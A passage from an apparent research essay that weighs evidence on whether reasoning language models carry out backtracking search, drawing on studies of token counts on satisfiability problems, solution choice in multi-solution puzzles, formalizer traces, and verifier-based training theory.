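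This is some of the better evidence for search. A fixed procedure for filling in a grid of constant size would not obviously take longer on puzzles that make a solver backtrack more. But averaging out slips might give the same result if puzzles with more conflicts also need longer deductions, which leave more room for mistakes.

The link disappears on the satisfiability problems used in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026). These problems ask whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a formula true. Verma built two families of formulas that no assignment satisfies, with similar numbers of variables and nearly the same number of clauses per variable. A solver called Glucose had up to 51 times as many conflicts on the harder family.

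If the models' token use had followed those conflicts, they should have used many more tokens on the harder family. Among runs that gave an answer before reaching a limit of 16,384 tokens, the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra used a median of 8,385 tokens on the harder family and 9,998 on the easier one. With larger formulas and twice the limit, the medians were 19,976 on the harder family and 17,889 on the easier one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three models without special training for long reasoning didn't use more tokens on the harder family either.

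One reason may be that Glucose does more than backtrack. After each conflict it records a new rule that keeps it from repeating the mistake elsewhere, and this helps much more on the easier family. A model that only backtracks after each contradiction could have similar amounts of work to do on both. The formulas also allow a shortcut, because they encode statements about whether certain sums are odd or even, and adding all these statements together immediately gives a contradiction. A solver that used this shortcut would need about the same number of tokens for either family, though Verma's results don't show that any model did.

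A conflict count therefore measures how hard a problem is for one particular solver. Plain backtracking that tries options in the same order as the model's text would be a fairer comparison for a chain of thought.

Predicting a token count from a solver's work also requires a conversion rate. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, assumed 20 tokens for each call to a solver's backtracking routine. One of the hardest problems in one family took 1,059 calls, or about 21,000 tokens, which fits easily within the tested models' context windows. At 50 tokens per call, it would take about 53,000. Neither rate is comparable with the 400 tokens per conflict for o1-preview, because a solver may make many calls before it reaches one conflict. Researchers can avoid choosing a rate by testing whether doubling the solver's work doubles the part of the output that grows.

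### When there is nothing to find

Verma's study also included random formulas with no solution. Their many clauses make contradictions easy for Glucose to find, and it needed fewer conflicts on them than on either of the other families. Yet all 28 of Nemotron's runs that gave an answer reached the 16,384-token limit, and almost none of the answers were right. Nemotron was always right on random formulas that had a solution.

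The contrast fits a search that stops when it finds a solution and otherwise exhausts the tree. It also fits a solver that keeps making random attempts, since neither would have finished. The random formulas were also longer, with more than twice as many clauses per variable as the other families, so each check probably took more text. Because every run hit the limit, we can't tell whether the runs would all have ended at about the same length.

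A smaller problem would make that test possible. With three options per step, a depth of 4 and 50 tokens per node, the full tree takes only 6,050 tokens. When there is one solution, a systematic search would use about half of those tokens on average, with wide variation between runs. When there is no solution, it would use all of them on every run. A real model's nodes may be much longer than 50 tokens, but the search would still use about twice as many tokens on average when there is no solution, and the number would vary less.

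Accuracy is a poor substitute for length as a measure of search, because a model can reach the right verdict without searching. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that some models score well on satisfiability problems by answering "satisfiable" too often. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave that answer for 88.3% of the formulas that had no solution. The study therefore also required models to write out an assignment that worked, which exposes lucky guesses, but in general no equally short proof exists for a formula with no solution.

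The bias can also run the other way. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, accuracy fell less with depth on statements that the rules could not prove than on statements they could. The paper attributes this to the models' conservative bias, though the pattern could look like evidence against search, which has more work to do when no proof exists. A model that answers "not provable" whenever it stops without a proof will be right on exactly the problems where a full search takes longest.

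### Which solution does a model give?

When a puzzle has several solutions, the one a model chooses can reveal the order in which it tried the options. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) wrote puzzles in which five entities each had to take a different one of five values. A list of facts excluded some combinations and left two, four or six solutions. Models could give any of these solutions, but each model tended to repeat the same one, and different models often favoured the same solution.

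Hou and Tang compared these answers with the first solution that each of two depth-first searches would find. Both searches tried values in the order the puzzle stated them. One filled in the entities by name, from the first to the fifth. The other started with the entity that had the fewest values left, a rule constraint solvers use because it tends to expose contradictions early.

They fixed the predictions before generating answers to new puzzles. On the versions where the two searches led to different solutions, the results were:

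| | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the search that starts with the fewest values | 48% | 48% | 42% |
| Answers matching the search in name order | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| Shift towards the predicted solution when the stated order of values was reversed | 42 points | 49 points | 43 points |
| Extra reasoning length per dead end | 1.3%, not clearly above zero | 2.3% | 2.4% |

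The row about reversal comes from a separate experiment that used arbitrary words as values, so that a familiar order such as V1, V2, V3 couldn't influence the answer. Reversing the order in which the prompt introduced the values had a large effect, while reversing the order of the excluded values in the facts had a small one. An ordered search would behave this way because it tries the values one after another, but has to check every fact before accepting a solution, wherever the fact appears.

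These shifts are hard to explain as recall of a memorised answer. Hou and Tang also took published logic grids that each had one solution and removed clues so that they had several. If the models remembered the published solutions, they should have preferred them. Once the researchers shuffled the presentation, the models gave the original solution about as often as predicted from search order.

When extra facts left only one solution to the five-entity puzzles, the models found it 95% to 100% of the time on average, even if they had rarely given it before. So the models' preference for certain answers can't be explained by an inability to produce the others.

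The study describes the models' outputs but not the computation that produced them. The entity with the fewest values left was also the one the facts mentioned most often, so a model might start there without counting anything. A model could also give the same first solution after a single pass of guesses and deductions, with no backtracking. Even on the versions chosen to separate the two searches, more than half of the answers didn't match the better prediction.

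If the written reasoning carried out this search, it should get longer when the search meets more dead ends. Hou and Tang counted these dead ends as the failed partial assignments that the better-matching search would visit before its first solution. For two of the models, each additional dead end was associated with about 2% more text. On a trace of 2,000 tokens, that is 40 to 50 tokens, close to the length of one node in the running example.

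But the evidence for this link is weak. Counting the dead ends of the name-order search predicted length almost as well. Hou and Tang also compared versions of a puzzle that differed only in the values' labels, and found a clear link in only one of six comparisons. The order of the options affects the answer, but the study can't establish that the extra text records a search through them.

The traces give a little more support for search. Hou and Tang cut them off at different points and sampled several continuations from each point. Around the first trial assignment, such as "Suppose E4 = V2", the continuations became 11 to 44 percentage points more likely to reach the original answer, depending on the model. That first trial matched the search's first choice in 18 of 23 traces for Olmo, but in only 10 of 24 for gpt-oss-20b.

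### Hints and hidden information

A hint about an early step should help a search more than a hint about a late one. In the running example, giving the first step leaves a tree of 3,280 nodes, while giving the last leaves 5,467, but either hint saves a fixed procedure one step. For a solver that relies on recall, a hint that names a method could remove nearly all the work, so the content of the hint matters as much as its effect.

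Most existing experiments give models too much help to separate these accounts. Giving models the key to Patel's symbol puzzles removed the search and most of the other difficulty at once. Hasan and colleagues' short strategy sketches let two GPT models finish quickly, but the sketches would have this effect whether the models normally searched for a strategy or tried to recall one. A better experiment would give models one step at a time, in random order, and measure how many tokens each step saved.

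Researchers can also hide information that a search needs. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to translate scheduling, planning and logic problems into programs and let the programs find the solutions. In 85% of the traces, the models started solving the problem anyway, by assigning, testing or ruling out values. These attempts made up 24% of all reasoning tokens.

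Amonkar and colleagues then replaced the problem's values with placeholders and gave the program the actual values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving from the traces without lowering the programs' accuracy. The difference gives a fairly direct estimate of how many tokens went to working out the solution rather than to reading the problem and designing the program.

The number of tokens used for solving grew with problem size on two of the four problem sets. Between the smallest and largest thirds of problems, the average rose from 3,873 to 10,971 on meeting planning and from 532 to 4,148 on logic grids. It didn't grow on calendar scheduling or block stacking. Total trace length would mix these changes with growth in the rest of the text.

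Their category is broader than search, because it includes values that follow directly from the clues. Even so, the study shows a problem with identifying search from a trace, since text can look like a search without contributing to the final output. For a given problem, the amount of solving had no detectable relationship with whether the program was correct, and most programs recomputed the answer. The same kind of text may matter much more on ordinary questions, where the model has to give the answer itself. Li and colleagues' audit of reasoning trees measured repetition and wrong rejections on such questions, but showing which steps the answer depends on requires an experiment that removes or changes them.

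### What better scaling after training implies

How a model learned to reason might seem like another clue to whether it is searching. Developers can train a model to imitate written-out searches, or let it make its own attempts and use a verifier to reward the correct ones. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compared these approaches mathematically and found that training with a verifier makes better use of longer outputs.

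Their measure combines accuracy with speed by giving a model one point for every token left in its budget after it first reaches the correct answer. With a budget of H tokens, a model that succeeds immediately gets about H points, and one that never succeeds gets none.

With n training examples and a token budget of H, a model that copies correct traces falls short of the best score by at least an amount proportional to H/√n in the worst case. A simple method that learns from a verifier falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n. Ignoring constants, 100 examples would leave the copying model short by a tenth of the budget and the verifier-trained model short by a hundredth. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap between them grows as √H.

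The reason is that correct traces for the same problem can vary greatly in length and style. A model that copies them has to learn from all of them, including slow routes to the answer, whereas a model that learns from a verifier only needs to learn which of its own attempts do better than average. The result therefore requires the original model to produce varied attempts, with a reasonable chance that some are noticeably better than its average. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in the models they examined.

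A guaranteed advantage that grows as √H shrinks as a share of the token budget H, so the difference in accuracy doesn't necessarily keep growing. For a budget of 10,000 tokens, √H is 100, or 1% of the maximum score. For a million tokens, it is 1,000, or 0.1%.

Their experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory, and the advantage of verifier-based methods grew with the token budget. They also compared s1, which learned from worked solutions, with a method that picks the best of several attempts. That method did better at every budget they tested, but it used a verifier while answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

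None of this shows that verifier-trained models search. The proof places no restrictions on the text before the answer, and the reward depends only on when the correct answer appears. A model could improve its score by searching more efficiently, but also by learning a procedure, making fewer slips or recalling the right method sooner. Because earlier correct answers score higher, a model that learned to solve a problem without searching would score highest.

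Copied search traces can still be useful for training. Mirtaheri and colleagues' small model learned to explore graphs from such traces. Setlur and colleagues' theorem only compares the two kinds of training as budgets and data grow, and a model that copies searches can still improve with more of both.
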